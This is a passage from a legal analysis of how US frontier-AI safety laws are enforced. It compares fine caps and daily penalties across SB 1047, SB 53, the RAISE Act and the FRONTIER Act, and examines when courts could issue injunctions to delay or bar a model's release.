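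The older laws also offer more remedies. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) adds that he is seeking monitoring systems, secure test environments and a civil penalty for each violation. New York's amended Act leaves the state's existing legal remedies intact, so James could combine a claim under it with claims under general law. But Bonta had an actual attack to cite, and he still filed four months after it. An attorney general who tried to use nuisance law against a model that had harmed nobody would have to persuade a judge from test results alone that the danger was real. The old bans on deployment would have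 posed much the same difficulty.

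## Fines: a share of training cost, a fixed cap or a charge per day

After an attorney general proves a violation, a court sets the fine, up to a maximum in the statute. Lawmakers have set that maximum as a share of the model's training cost, a fixed sum, or a sum for each day the violation lasts. For a first violation lasting 30 days, the maximum would be $1 million under California's current law and $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. Under SB 1047, it depended on training cost and would have been about $69 million for a plausible frontier model.

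### SB 1047's share of training cost

From its introduction to its veto, California's SB 1047 capped a developer's fine at 10 percent of the model's cost for a first violation and 30 percent for any later one, but the legislature changed how that cost was defined. The bill introduced in February 2024 used "the cost, excluding labor cost, to develop the covered model", and the April 16 text kept that wording. On June 5, the legislature replaced development cost with the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training. That formula remained in the bill sent to Governor Newsom.

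The early base excluded salaries but could have included purchased data, failed experiments, electricity and rent, and the state and the company could have disputed every item. The later base, computing cost, was narrower and easier to check. Anyone who knows how many operations a training run used can estimate that cost from public prices, without seeing the company's accounts.

The enrolled bill set smaller, fixed fines for other companies. An operator of a large computing cluster that failed to check its customers faced a fine of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The same clause covered auditors who broke the audit rules, although, as written, its $50,000 figure applied only to the section on computing clusters.

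### A worked example

The computing cost of a model depends on how many operations its training took, how fast the chips worked and what an hour on one chip costs. Suppose that training took 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the usual legal threshold. Each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, and cloud companies charged $2 per chip-hour. ("Useful" matters because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so they run well below their advertised speed.)

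- 5 × 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 per second = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds
- 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 347 million chip-hours
- 347 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $694 million

SB 1047's cap would then have been about $69 million for a first violation and $208 million for a later one.

The law firm Foley & Lardner gave a similar figure while the bill was pending, estimating that a model trained with 10^26 operations costs about $100 million to train. At that rate, this model would cost $500 million, and the cap on a first fine would be $50 million.

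These caps depend heavily on the assumed chip speed and rental price. At $4 per chip-hour, the first cap doubles to $139 million. With newer chips that perform 10^15 useful operations per second and rent for $3 an hour, the same training run costs $417 million and the first cap falls to $42 million. As chips improve, a developer could therefore train an equally dangerous model and face a smaller fine. However, the bill covered a model trained from scratch only if it cost more than $100 million, so the two caps for such a model could not fall below $10 million and $30 million.

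The bill set no overall limit on a developer's fines. Four separate violations involving one model could have led to fines of 10, 30, 30 and 30 percent of the model's computing cost, or 100 percent in total.

### What the base leaves out, and who calculates it

Besides salaries and data, the later base probably excluded the experiments that lead up to a final training run, since the bill counted only the computing "used to train the covered model". It also excluded the computing used to run the model for customers and any revenue from the model. A company that made billions from a model that cost $694 million to train would face the same cap as if the model had failed commercially.

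The bill would have valued a developer's computing at the market price, even if the developer owned its chips and paid much less per hour than a cloud customer. The base would therefore have overstated what some developers spent, but companies could not have lowered their caps by building their own data centres.

Training cost is also an imperfect guide to danger, because a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one (knowledge distillation) and get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. For fine-tuned models, SB 1047's fine clause did not settle whether the base included only the fine-tuning or the original training as well. On the assumptions above, the 3 × 10^25 operations that made a fine-tuned model newly covered under the bill cost about $42 million. The first cap would have been about $4 million if the base included only the fine-tuning, and could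 have been nearly 20 times higher if it included both.

The fine clause in the July 3 text also did not specify who would calculate the training cost. Whether a model cost enough for the bill to cover it depended on the developer's reasonable assessment of prices "at the start of training". The fine clause instead used prices "at the time of training". After the state had obtained the operation count from the developer, a judge would presumably have heard experts from both sides. The experts would have disagreed about the price, because cloud companies charge less for long contracts than for a few hours, and different chips have different rates.

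New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the State Senate in March 2025, capped fines at 5 percent of computing cost for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. These percentages were half of those in California's SB 1047, but they applied to the total computing cost of all the developer's frontier models, as the developer itself reported it. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025) found the same percentages in Bores's Assembly bill and described that bill as inspired by SB 1047.

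A developer with only the model in the example would have faced caps of about $35 million and $104 million. With three such models, the caps would have been $104 million and $312 million. The New York formula sets a higher cap than SB 1047 when the developer's total is more than twice the cost of the model involved in the violation. It also deals better with distillation, because a violation involving a cheap model carries the same cap as one involving the developer's most expensive model.

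The weakness was that developers reported the total themselves. A developer had to send the attorney general an updated figure once a year, with its audit report, so the court would have had no total from which to calculate a fine for a violation before the first report. Developers also had a reason to choose low prices when estimating their costs, because a lower total meant a lower fine. Knowingly reporting a false figure would have been another violation, but the court would have had to calculate that fine from the same false figure.

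Both bills addressed the possibility that a company might put its model in a subsidiary with few assets. They would have required courts to hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and that structure would frustrate recovery of the penalties.

### The fixed caps, and the cut in New York

New York's legislature had replaced the percentages with fixed sums by the time it passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The penalty section that Hochul signed that December, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *§ 1422* (2026), allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, depending on severity. SB 1047 would have set the same caps for a $100 million model. For the model in the worked example, the cap for a first violation would have been about 70 percent lower than under the percentages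 in New York's first draft.

Hochul then negotiated a much larger cut. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists lower penalties among the changes she and legislative leaders agreed on when she signed the bill. The Paypers reports that the amended Act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both limits are 90 percent lower than before.

Industry groups had fought the bill while the higher caps were in it. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. The campaign may not have caused the cut in the caps, because Hochul had wanted New York's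 law to match California's, and matching its penalties would have meant caps near $1 million even without lobbying.

Under SB 53, a court can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and the cap does not rise for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 has the same $1 million and $3 million caps as New York.

A fixed sum is simple because nobody has to estimate the price of a chip-hour, and the developer knows in advance how much it could be fined. But legislators must vote to raise it, while a fine set as a percentage of training cost rises automatically as companies spend more on training. A fixed sum also treats companies of very different sizes alike. A $1 million fine is about 17 hours of revenue for a developer that only just passes the $500 million revenue test, and a few minutes of revenue for the largest developers.

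### What counts as one violation

If the fine for each violation has a low cap, the total fine depends on how a court counts violations. A developer that releases a model without a transparency report has probably committed one violation. The count is harder if the developer publishes a report with three false statements about the model's risks, because the attorney general could allege three violations and the developer could argue that one misleading report is one violation. Similarly, if a developer skips five tests promised in its safety framework, a court could count five violations or one.

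Even twenty violations, a high count, would bring the cap to only $20 million in California and $58 million in New York, both below SB 1047's cap for a single violation in the worked example. A judge might also resist a count that seemed designed to multiply the fine, particularly since each statute ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

The cap on fines in New York and Illinois is higher for "subsequent" violations, which might mean any violation after the first or only those committed after a court has ruled on the first. On the narrower reading, a developer could break the law on several releases while its first case was still in progress and face only the lower cap for each of them.

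SB 1047 also left unclear whether the count of violations started again with each new model. Its 30 percent figure applied to "that value", meaning the cost of training the covered model. If a company broke the law with one model in 2026 and another in 2027, the second breach would be the company's second violation but the first involving the new model.

Several states can also fine a developer for the same conduct. Releasing a model without a transparency report could break the law in California, New York and Illinois, which would bring the combined cap for a first violation to $3 million. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would end much of that overlap by displacing state rules on the same subjects.

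### Fines by the day

The FRONTIER Act would cap fines at $1 million per violation but count each day a violation continues as a separate violation. A developer that published its transparency report 90 days late could owe up to $90 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The US attorney general could sue, as could any state attorney general who had signed up to receive the federal reports. A state case would have to wait while a federal case over the same violations was in progress.

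The bill applies this fine to its transparency and reporting duties, including a developer's duty to follow its own safety framework. A second clause with the same daily cap covers "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These companies would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

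The second fine covers failing to hire such an organization, denying it access or not sending the required reports, but not refusing to fix the problems it finds. A developer told that its safeguards are inadequate has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do. If it replies that it will do very little, the organization can say so in its opinion, but the developer has still met the duty that carries the fine.

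A smaller charge of $10,000 a day applies to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model without a current registration. The charge is fixed, so a court could not reduce it for a minor lapse. Read literally, the $1 million clause covers the same failure, because both are in the same section of the bill, but courts usually apply the more specific penalty.

RAISE Act 2.0 would apply New York's existing fine amounts per day. According to PYMNTS, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, so a repeat violation lasting 30 days could cost $90 million. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also sets a daily fine, for deploying a system outside its federal testing program. Some bills have separate fines for disobeying a suspension order.

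To count the days for a daily charge, a court has to decide whether a violation is still going on. A missing report is a fairly clear case, since the developer remains in breach until it publishes the report. A false statement is arguably a continuing violation for as long as it stays on the company's website.

The number of days to charge for is less clear when a release breaks the safety framework. If a developer promised two weeks of testing and skipped the tests, the state would argue that the violation continued every day the untested model was available. The developer would argue that it broke its promise once, on the day of release. If the court agreed with the developer, the potential fine would fall from tens of millions of dollars to $1 million.

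When a violation continues, a daily fine gives the developer a reason to publish the report or withdraw the model before any judgment, because each further day adds to the possible fine. Under a fixed cap, a developer that has already missed the deadline gains less by acting quickly. The court may treat a long delay as more severe, but it cannot fine the developer more than $1 million for that violation.

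The table compares the ordinary fines for developers. Its last column uses the $694 million model from the worked example. It assumes that the developer has trained no other model and that a court finds one violation, which continues for the whole period. For SB 1047, it also assumes that any condition of harm or imminent threat was met.

| Text | Cap for a first violation | Cap for a later violation | Highest fine for a first violation lasting 30 days |
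|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February to early June 2024 | 10% of development cost, without labour | 30% of the same cost | Depends on development cost |
| SB 1047, from June 5, 2024 | 10% of the model's computing cost | 30% of the same cost | $69 million |
| RAISE Act as introduced | 5% of the computing cost of all the developer's frontier models | 15% of the same cost | $35 million |
| RAISE Act as passed and signed | $10 million | $30 million | $10 million |
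| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| SB 315 | $1 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $1 million a day | $1 million a day | $30 million |
| FRONTIER Act, registration | $10,000 a day | $10,000 a day | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act 2.0 | $1 million a day | $3 million a day | $30 million |

### When breaking the rule pays

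A fine can affect a release beforehand only if the company expects it to cost more than waiting. Let G be what a developer gains by releasing a model early in breach of the law, F the fine, and p the probability that the state discovers the breach, sues and wins. If the company cares only about money, an early release pays when

G > p × F

To deter the release, the fine has to exceed G ÷ p, where G is the gain from the breach and p is the probability that the state catches it. If the state would catch the breach half the time, the fine has to be more than twice the gain.

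Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in $1 million in about 11 minutes and $3 million in about 34 minutes. It would take in the $10 million in the RAISE Act as signed in just under two hours, and the $69 million in the SB 1047 example in about 13 hours.

These comparisons give a sense of scale, but a developer that delays a model still earns revenue from its older ones. The gain from releasing early is the extra revenue the new model brings in while the developer should have been waiting.

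A company with Anthropic's revenue takes in about $129 million a day, or $1.8 billion over two weeks. If its safety framework promised two more weeks of testing before a release, but it released the model at once and completed the tests afterward, the breach would last 14 days. If the new model raised revenue by just 1 percent, releasing it early would bring in an extra $18 million.

Suppose p is one half and the court imposes the maximum fine. The expected fine for a first violation is then $500,000 under any of the three current state laws. It would have been $5 million under the RAISE Act as signed and would be $7 million under the FRONTIER Act. All of these are less than $18 million. The expected fine is $21 million for a repeat violation under RAISE Act 2.0 and about $35 million for a first violation under SB 1047's formula, so either would make the early release unprofitable on average.

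Revenue overstates the gain because running the model costs money. If the company keeps half of the $18 million, its $9 million gain is still more than the expected fine under the FRONTIER Act.

The probability of a fine matters as much as its size. Under SB 1047's first cap, the expected fine exceeds the $18 million only if that probability, p, is above 26 percent. The enrolled bill generally allowed a developer to be fined only after harm or an imminent threat, and most early releases would probably have led to neither. A company that saw a 5 percent chance of causing such harm or threat and losing in court would have expected to pay about $3.5 million. SB 1047's fine looks like the strongest of the state fines, but at that probability it would have deterred this release less than the smaller, unconditional fine in the RAISE Act as signed.

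With a daily fine, whether a breach is profitable may not depend on how long it lasts. If the new model brings in an extra $1.3 million each day and the expected fine grows by $500,000 each day, the company gains more than it expects to lose whether the breach lasts a week or a year. The length does matter if most of the gain comes early, for instance because the company wanted to launch before a rival, since the fine keeps growing after the advantage has gone.

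The current caps look more adequate for duties to publish than for duties to follow a safety framework. A developer that has already tested its model can write the required report in days and publish it at release. It gains little by omitting the report, so even a modest chance of a $1 million fine may be enough to deter it. It can gain far more by breaking its safety framework, because following the framework can mean holding back a finished product, but the state laws set the same cap for both breaches.

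### What a developer risks besides the fine

A court finding that a developer broke its own safety promises could also damage its reputation with business customers, investors and staff, even if the fine were trivial. The extent of the damage is hard to predict. Most customers will not read a safety framework closely enough to judge a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, although a court's judgment would carry more weight than a watchdog's accusation.

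Developers also have reason to take a small fine seriously because New York and Illinois set higher caps for repeat violations. Frontier developers release several models a year, so a company that habitually ignored the law would soon face those caps. It would also attract investigators, making violations in later releases more likely to be caught. But if the higher cap is still only $3 million, a large developer might treat the fines as a routine cost.

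A lawsuit can also expose documents. During discovery, each side must hand over relevant material, which might include test results and messages in which employees objected to a release. This could matter a great deal under California's *SB 53*, which exempts incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk from the state's public records law. A lawsuit may be one of the few ways for such material to become public. A company can limit the exposure by settling early, which a low cap makes cheap, or by asking the judge to keep documents confidential.

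The largest sums may come from private claims. If a model contributed to thousands of deaths, the victims' claims would far exceed any fine in these bills, and proof that the developer had ignored its own framework could help them show negligence. The enrolled SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, punitive damages and legal fees along with the fine, so a developer could have lost more than 10 percent of computing cost. Private liability does little, though, about a breach that causes no harm, or causes harm that nobody can trace to the model. Victims would also have to win their cases, and the developer will often be able to blame the person who misused its model.

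All four considerations add to what the company expects to lose, so a small fine may deter more than its size alone would. But they mostly depend on someone discovering the breach.

### The case against larger fines

Delaying a model's release can also hurt the public, because the model might have helped researchers find a drug or programmers repair a security flaw. A company that risks a very large fine may hold back a safe model because it fears a court will later misjudge its precautions. In a letter to Hochul, the trade group Chamber of Progress argued that the RAISE Act lacked "a concrete benefit to public welfare", according to Transformer.

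This objection is stronger against a duty of reasonable care than against a duty to publish a report on the day of release. Honest companies may disagree about how much care is enough, and a large fine gives them a reason to delay further than safety requires. A duty to publish leaves less room for error, and a developer can avoid the fine by publishing, so raising it to $10 million or $30 million should not delay many useful models. The FRONTIER Act also would not treat an inaccurate statement in these reports as a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

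Large fines would also give developers more reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. A company that risks a $100 million fine for skipping two promised weeks of testing could promise "appropriate" testing instead, which would protect it from the fine without making the public safer. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks. The state laws set no such minimum, so raising their fines alone would be risky.

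Small companies have a stronger complaint about daily charges. The FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million a day applies to any frontier model developer that breaks a duty covering it, whatever its revenue. At that rate, a start-up with $10 million in annual revenue would owe a full year's revenue after ten days, while a company with Anthropic's revenue would take almost 129 years to owe a year's revenue. A court could set a much lower sum for the start-up, which could also argue that the fine violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. But the start-up would have to decide whether to release its model before knowing how lenient the judge would be.

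## Injunctions against releasing a model

A developer that would rather pay a fine than delay its model can still release it. An injunction can prevent the release, but only if the law authorizes a judge to issue one and the attorney general obtains it before the launch.

### From complaint to contempt

Suppose an employee tells a state attorney general on Monday that a developer will release a model on Friday without running the tests in its safety framework. The state's lawyers need to ask for a permanent injunction in their complaint, even though a final judgment will take a year or more. In New York, for instance, a plaintiff who sues only for money generally cannot get a preliminary injunction, so a complaint that sought only a fine would leave the developer free to release the model on Friday.

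Lawyers seeking to block a release file sworn statements with the complaint and request a temporary restraining order. In California, they normally have to notify the developer by 10 a.m. on the court day before they see the judge, so a hearing the next court day is realistic. A judge can waive notice if a warning would defeat the purpose of the order, for example because the developer might publish the model's weights that night. In federal court, an order made without notice expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. In California, the judge must schedule a fuller hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

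At the fuller hearing, the judge decides whether to grant a preliminary injunction. Both sides submit written statements from experts, and often no witness testifies in person. The model will probably be obsolete by the end of the trial, so in practice the preliminary ruling determines whether the model is released.

A private plaintiff usually has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves mistaken. For a launch worth millions of dollars a day, the bond could be very large. California and New York exempt their own governments from the bond. The federal rule exempts the United States but not the states, so a state attorney general in federal court would need the judge to set a low amount.

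The timing of the suit also affects whether an injunction stays in force during an appeal. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires the defendant to change the status quo, but not one that forbids a change. An order not to release a model would therefore stay in force. The appeal would suspend an order to publish a missing report, and probably an order to withdraw a model already on sale.

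A company that releases the model despite the order is in contempt. The fixed punishments are small in California, where a court can impose a fine of up to $1,000 and five days in jail for each act of contempt. But the court can also jail a person until they do something within their power, such as taking a model offline. Other courts use daily fines to force compliance. In 2022, a New York judge fined Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to comply with the attorney general's subpoena for documents.

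### The tests for a preliminary injunction

The leading federal case is *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups tried to restrict the Navy's use of sonar during training off southern California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court ruled for the Navy. It held that a plaintiff must show that:

- it is likely to win the case
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order
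- the balance of hardships favours it
- the order is in the public interest

The Supreme Court held that the lower court was too lenient in accepting a "possibility" of irreparable harm. This matters for frontier models because a release can pose a serious risk even when harm is unlikely, as with a 2 percent chance of thousands of deaths.

The government must meet the same four requirements as a private party to get a temporary injunction, unless Congress has clearly relaxed them. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied all four to the National Labor Relations Board, although a statute specifically let the board seek temporary injunctions.

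California makes injunctions easier for public authorities to get. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county wanted to stop a company from dumping kinds of hazardous waste that the county said the company's permit did not cover. The state's Supreme Court set out a test for cases where a government sues under a law that specifically provides for injunctions. If the government shows that it will probably win, the judge presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. If the defendant then shows that the injunction would cause it grave or irreparable harm, the judge drops the presumption and weighs the actual harms to both sides, along with the strength of the case.

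A frontier developer could probably rebut the presumption if it would lose major customers because of a delay. The attorney general would then have to explain what harm the release might do. But if the developer could show only a modest loss from a two-week delay, the attorney general might win without proving how dangerous the model was.

To get a preliminary injunction in New York, a plaintiff must normally show a likelihood of success, a danger of irreparable injury and a balance of hardships in their favour. The attorney general has less to prove under some statutes. In *People v. Greenberg* (2016), a fraud case against former executives of the insurer AIG, New York's highest court held that a reasonable likelihood of continuing violations was enough for the attorney general to get a permanent injunction, without showing irreparable harm, under the state's securities law or Executive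 Law 63(12), a general law against business misconduct. Judges have applied a similar rule to preliminary injunctions under 63(12).

### How SB 1047's injunction clause changed

Until the amendments of July 3, 2024, a clause in SB 1047 let a court grant "preventive relief", including an order to delete a model and its weights. The court could grant it only after death, injury, property damage or theft, or in response to an imminent threat to public safety. Another paragraph let the court order a full shutdown, which would require the developer to stop training or operating the model and any derivatives the developer controlled. That paragraph did not require harm or an imminent threat, except for violations before 2026.

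The July amendments put these powers in one clause. A court could order a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model, but only if the model itself had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. This limit would have restricted even minor orders, such as requiring a developer to submit a safety protocol it had refused to hand over, if its model seemed harmless. The bill also allowed "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but a judge would probably have hesitated to use those words to get around an express limit.

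In August, the legislature cut the clause to "injunctive or declaratory relief" and applied the harm condition to fines instead. The enrolled text let the attorney general sue for any violation, although some accounts of the amendments said that the attorney general could no longer sue before a catastrophe. The legislature had written a harm condition for injunctions a month earlier, so it is unlikely to have left the condition out of the final clause by mistake.

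Calvin had expected general California law to limit injunctions to cases of irreparable injury. But because SB 1047 specifically provided for injunctions, the attorney general could have relied on the presumption from *IT Corp.* and might not have had to prove such an injury.

The enrolled bill no longer listed deletion or shutdown as remedies, but a judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown. The bill required developers to build a shutdown capability before training began. Deletion would have been hard to justify before trial, since a developer that later won its case could not have recovered the weights.

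### New York's lost clause, and two silent laws

The RAISE Act as first signed similarly let New York's attorney general seek "injunctive or declaratory relief" for violations of section 1421, which contained the ban on dangerous deployments (Counsel Stack, *§ 1422 — Violations*, 2026). Willkie (2025) also listed injunctions among the bill's remedies. The attorney general could therefore have asked a judge to forbid a release because the model posed an unreasonable risk, before any harm occurred. The act tied all remedies for these violations to their severity, so a judge might have refused to stop a launch over a minor defect in a document.

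The amended Act repealed both that clause and the ban. The clause's replacement, section 1427 in the text published by the New York State Senate, lets the attorney general sue "to recover a civil penalty". It neither mentions injunctions nor excludes them, and section 1424 preserves "rights or remedies under existing law".

SB 53 also provides only civil penalties for breaches of its safety duties, though it lets an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger ask a court for an injunction. Published summaries of Illinois's SB 315 describe the fines and mention no injunction, which suggests that Illinois made the same choice.

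### Whether general state law could fill the gap

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A violation of almost any other statute can count as an "unlawful" practice, which lets a plaintiff seek remedies under the Unfair Competition Law. A court may issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in such a practice, so the attorney general can seek one before a model is released. If a developer plans to release a model without its transparency report, the attorney general could argue that the release would violate SB 53 and therefore be an unlawful business practice.

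A developer would reply that the legislature deliberately left injunctions out. SB 53 has its own penalty for these breaches, and its drafters knew how to authorise an injunction, since they did so in the provision for employees. The bill's author had also included injunctions in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. A developer could add that district attorneys, some city attorneys and certain private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. If they could all use it to enforce SB 53's duties, the attorney general would lose much of the exclusive control over penalties that SB 53 gives that office.

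These arguments have some merit but are probably not strong enough. The Unfair Competition Law adds its remedies to those in other statutes unless a statute expressly provides otherwise, and SB 53 does not. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let plaintiffs base Unfair Competition Law claims on violations of a federal banking law, even though Congress had repealed the right to sue under that law. A judge worried about private suits could also reject them without stopping the attorney general, whom SB 53 clearly makes responsible for enforcing it.

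New York's Executive Law 63(12) is less useful before a launch. It lets the attorney general seek an injunction against "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business, which would include breaches of the RAISE Act. Conduct that affects more than one person can count as repeated, so releasing a model to thousands of customers without the required report might well qualify. Before the release, however, there may be no illegal act involving that model. In that case, the attorney general would have to rely on earlier breaches, such as missing reports on previous models. The law also requires five days' notice, although a judge can issue a temporary order in the meantime.

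Legislative history gives a developer in New York a better argument against an injunction than a developer in California has. New York's legislature repealed an injunction clause in a signed statute, and the attorney general would be using a general law, Executive Law 63(12), to regain that power. The state would answer that the bill repealing the clause also preserved existing remedies, and that 63(12), in force since the 1950s, is among the best known of these. That answer seems stronger when a breach continues after release than when the state is trying to stop a first launch.

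Because section 63(12) applies to any person in business, it could also reach the smaller developers that the RAISE Act's penalty clause leaves out. New York's General Business Law section 349 allows an injunction against a company that is "about to engage" in deceptive conduct. This could help against a developer that plans to launch a model with false claims about its safety tests. Since February 2026, the attorney general has also been able to use section 349 against unfair practices, including those likely to cause substantial injury that people cannot reasonably avoid. Illinois's Consumer Fraud Act similarly lets the state act against a company that is about to use an unlawful practice.

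A judge enforcing SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act through a general law could order only what those statutes require, because the general law does not make their duties stricter. To stop a release because the model is dangerous, an attorney general would have to rely on public nuisance law or the vaguer ban on "unfair" practices. No court is known to have applied either to an unreleased AI model.

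### When an order to comply delays a launch

A compliance injunction can temporarily have the same effect as a ban on deployment. Under New York's amended Act, a developer must publish its transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model. A developer can comply by publishing the report or by not deploying the model, so a judge could order it not to deploy until it publishes a report with the required contents. California's wording has the same effect.

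The length of the delay would depend on what the developer had left undone. A developer that had finished its report but not posted it could comply in an hour, while one that had tested its model but written nothing might need several days. A developer that had never run the tests might publish a report admitting this, which would arguably meet the duty to publish. The attorney general would then need to enforce the developer's duty to follow its own safety framework instead. If the developer had committed there to two weeks of testing before release, an order to comply would delay the launch by about two weeks.

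In some frameworks, the developer promises not to release a model above a certain danger level until particular safeguards are in place. If nobody knows how to build those safeguards, a court order to keep the promise could block the release indefinitely. The developer might then rewrite its framework and ask the judge to lift the order. The judge could make that harder by requiring advance notice of any change to the promise, but could not easily force the developer to keep a promise that the law allows it to withdraw.

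New York's rule against deploying a model without a current disclosure statement could also delay a launch. The regulator can charge only $1,000 a day for a missing statement, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. An injunction under section 63(12) would be a much greater threat, though the developer could end it by filing the statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

### The pending bills

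The FRONTIER Act would let the federal and state attorneys general who can sue for fines also seek "an injunction ensuring compliance" with its transparency and reporting duties. Since a developer would have to publish a report before or at deployment, a federal judge could delay a launch, as a state judge could. A company deploying a model confidentially for security reasons could publish the report later, but it would still have to send it to the Commerce Department by the time of deployment.

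The compliance injunction also covers the bill's registration rule, so a judge could order a large developer to keep a model off the market until it filed its disclosure statement.

The bill also allows injunctions to enforce the independent verification rules against the largest developers. The government could use one to make a company hire a licensed assessor or give the assessor access to its systems, but could not make it follow the assessor's advice or withhold a model in the meantime.

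To get a compliance injunction, the government would have to meet the ordinary federal test. The FRONTIER Act removes the need to show irreparable harm when the government enforces an emergency order under another section, but the clauses on compliance injunctions do not. After *Starbucks*, a court would probably treat that difference as deliberate. The government would have to explain what irreparable harm a missing report would cause. It might argue that people who used the model in the meantime had lost their only chance to learn about its risks beforehand.

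The Justice Department also could not use a compliance injunction to ban a dangerous model indirectly. Under the bill, the emergency procedure is the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A case about a missing report would rest on a different ground. This restriction does not bind state attorneys general, who are not federal officials. But the bill would displace many state duties, so an Unfair Competition Law claim based on a duty in SB 53 would probably fail, while a nuisance claim under generally applicable law could survive.

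RAISE Act 2.0 would go further than any state law now in force. According to StateScoop, New York's attorney general could seek court orders to halt dangerous activities, including orders that restrict a model's deployment in the state. If danger alone is enough, a judge could stop even a developer that had published every document and followed its framework. Because the statute would expressly authorise these orders, the state could argue, as in *Greenberg*, that it need not show irreparable harm. The bill would also require developers to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours, which would help the attorney general learn of a danger in time.

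| Text | What it provides on injunctions | Could a judge bar a release because the model is dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, before July 3, 2024 | Orders including deletion of weights, after harm or an imminent threat; shutdown under a separate paragraph | Yes |
| SB 1047, July 3, 2024 | Orders to modify, shut down or delete, after harm or an imminent threat | Yes, if the model met that condition |
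| SB 1047, enrolled | Injunctions for any violation | Yes |
| RAISE Act as passed | Injunctions for violations of its safety section | Yes |
| RAISE Act as amended | Silent; preserves existing remedies | Only under general law |
| SB 53 | Silent on its safety duties | Only under general law |
| SB 315 | None in published summaries | Probably only under general law |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Compliance injunctions | No |
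| RAISE Act 2.0 | Orders restricting deployment | Yes, within New York |

### Proving a harm that has not happened

Even under a statute with a clear ban, a request for an injunction could fail because future danger is hard to prove. Under *Winter*, a judge who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely should refuse the injunction.

Courts have some experience with rare but irreversible harms. In 2011, five states asked a federal appeals court to order the closure of shipping locks near Chicago to keep invasive carp out of Lake Michigan. The judges found a "non-trivial chance" of an invasion and accepted that it would do irreparable harm. They considered this enough evidence of harm at that stage, but refused the injunction because the closure would be costly and government agencies were already working on the problem. A developer with a serious safety program could make a similar argument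 about its own precautions.

The state can improve its chances of getting an injunction by asking for a short delay instead of a permanent ban. A judge who is unwilling to ban a model may be willing to delay its release for three weeks while outside testers repeat a test that gave worrying results. The developer can recover most of what it loses from such a delay, whereas an epidemic that the model helped cause could not be reversed. If the developer broke a promise to run that test, the judge could also order the delay without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

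### Time, territory and published weights

A case can fail because it takes too long. California's attorney general and three city attorneys sued Uber and Lyft in May 2020 for classifying their drivers as contractors. A judge granted a preliminary injunction in August and an appeals court upheld it in October, but the order never took effect because the courts had suspended it during the appeal. In November, voters approved a measure that exempted the companies from the law at issue.

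An order against an unreleased model would have two advantages. It would preserve the existing situation, and an appeal would not automatically suspend it. But developers often announce a model and release it on the same day, which may leave the state no time to seek an order. If the developer releases the model in stages, the state may have time to stop the wider release, but the first users will already have access.

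Geography limits New York's injunctions more than California's. An injunction binds a person or company wherever it acts, so a California judge could order a company based there not to launch its model anywhere. The company would argue that California was regulating business in other states, but the decision to launch and much of the work on the model would have happened in California. A New York judge would probably limit an order against a California company to New York users, and RAISE Act 2.0's deployment orders would apply only within the state. The company could block New York IP addresses and release the model in the other 49 states, and some New Yorkers would still reach it with software that hides their location.

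A New York order might still change a national launch. New York is a large market with many banks and media companies, and a developer may not want to explain to customers elsewhere why a judge thought its model was too dangerous to release in New York. But keeping the model out of one state would give that state very little protection against a harm such as a pandemic, because the virus could come from anywhere.

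After a developer publishes a model's weights, a court can order it to remove them from its website. The order can also bind people who knowingly help the developer evade it, but generally not strangers who have already downloaded the weights. An injunction is therefore most valuable just before publication. A judge could forbid a company from publishing the weights but let it sell access to the model with safeguards, which would prevent an irreversible release and leave the company most of its revenue.

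### The prior-restraint objection

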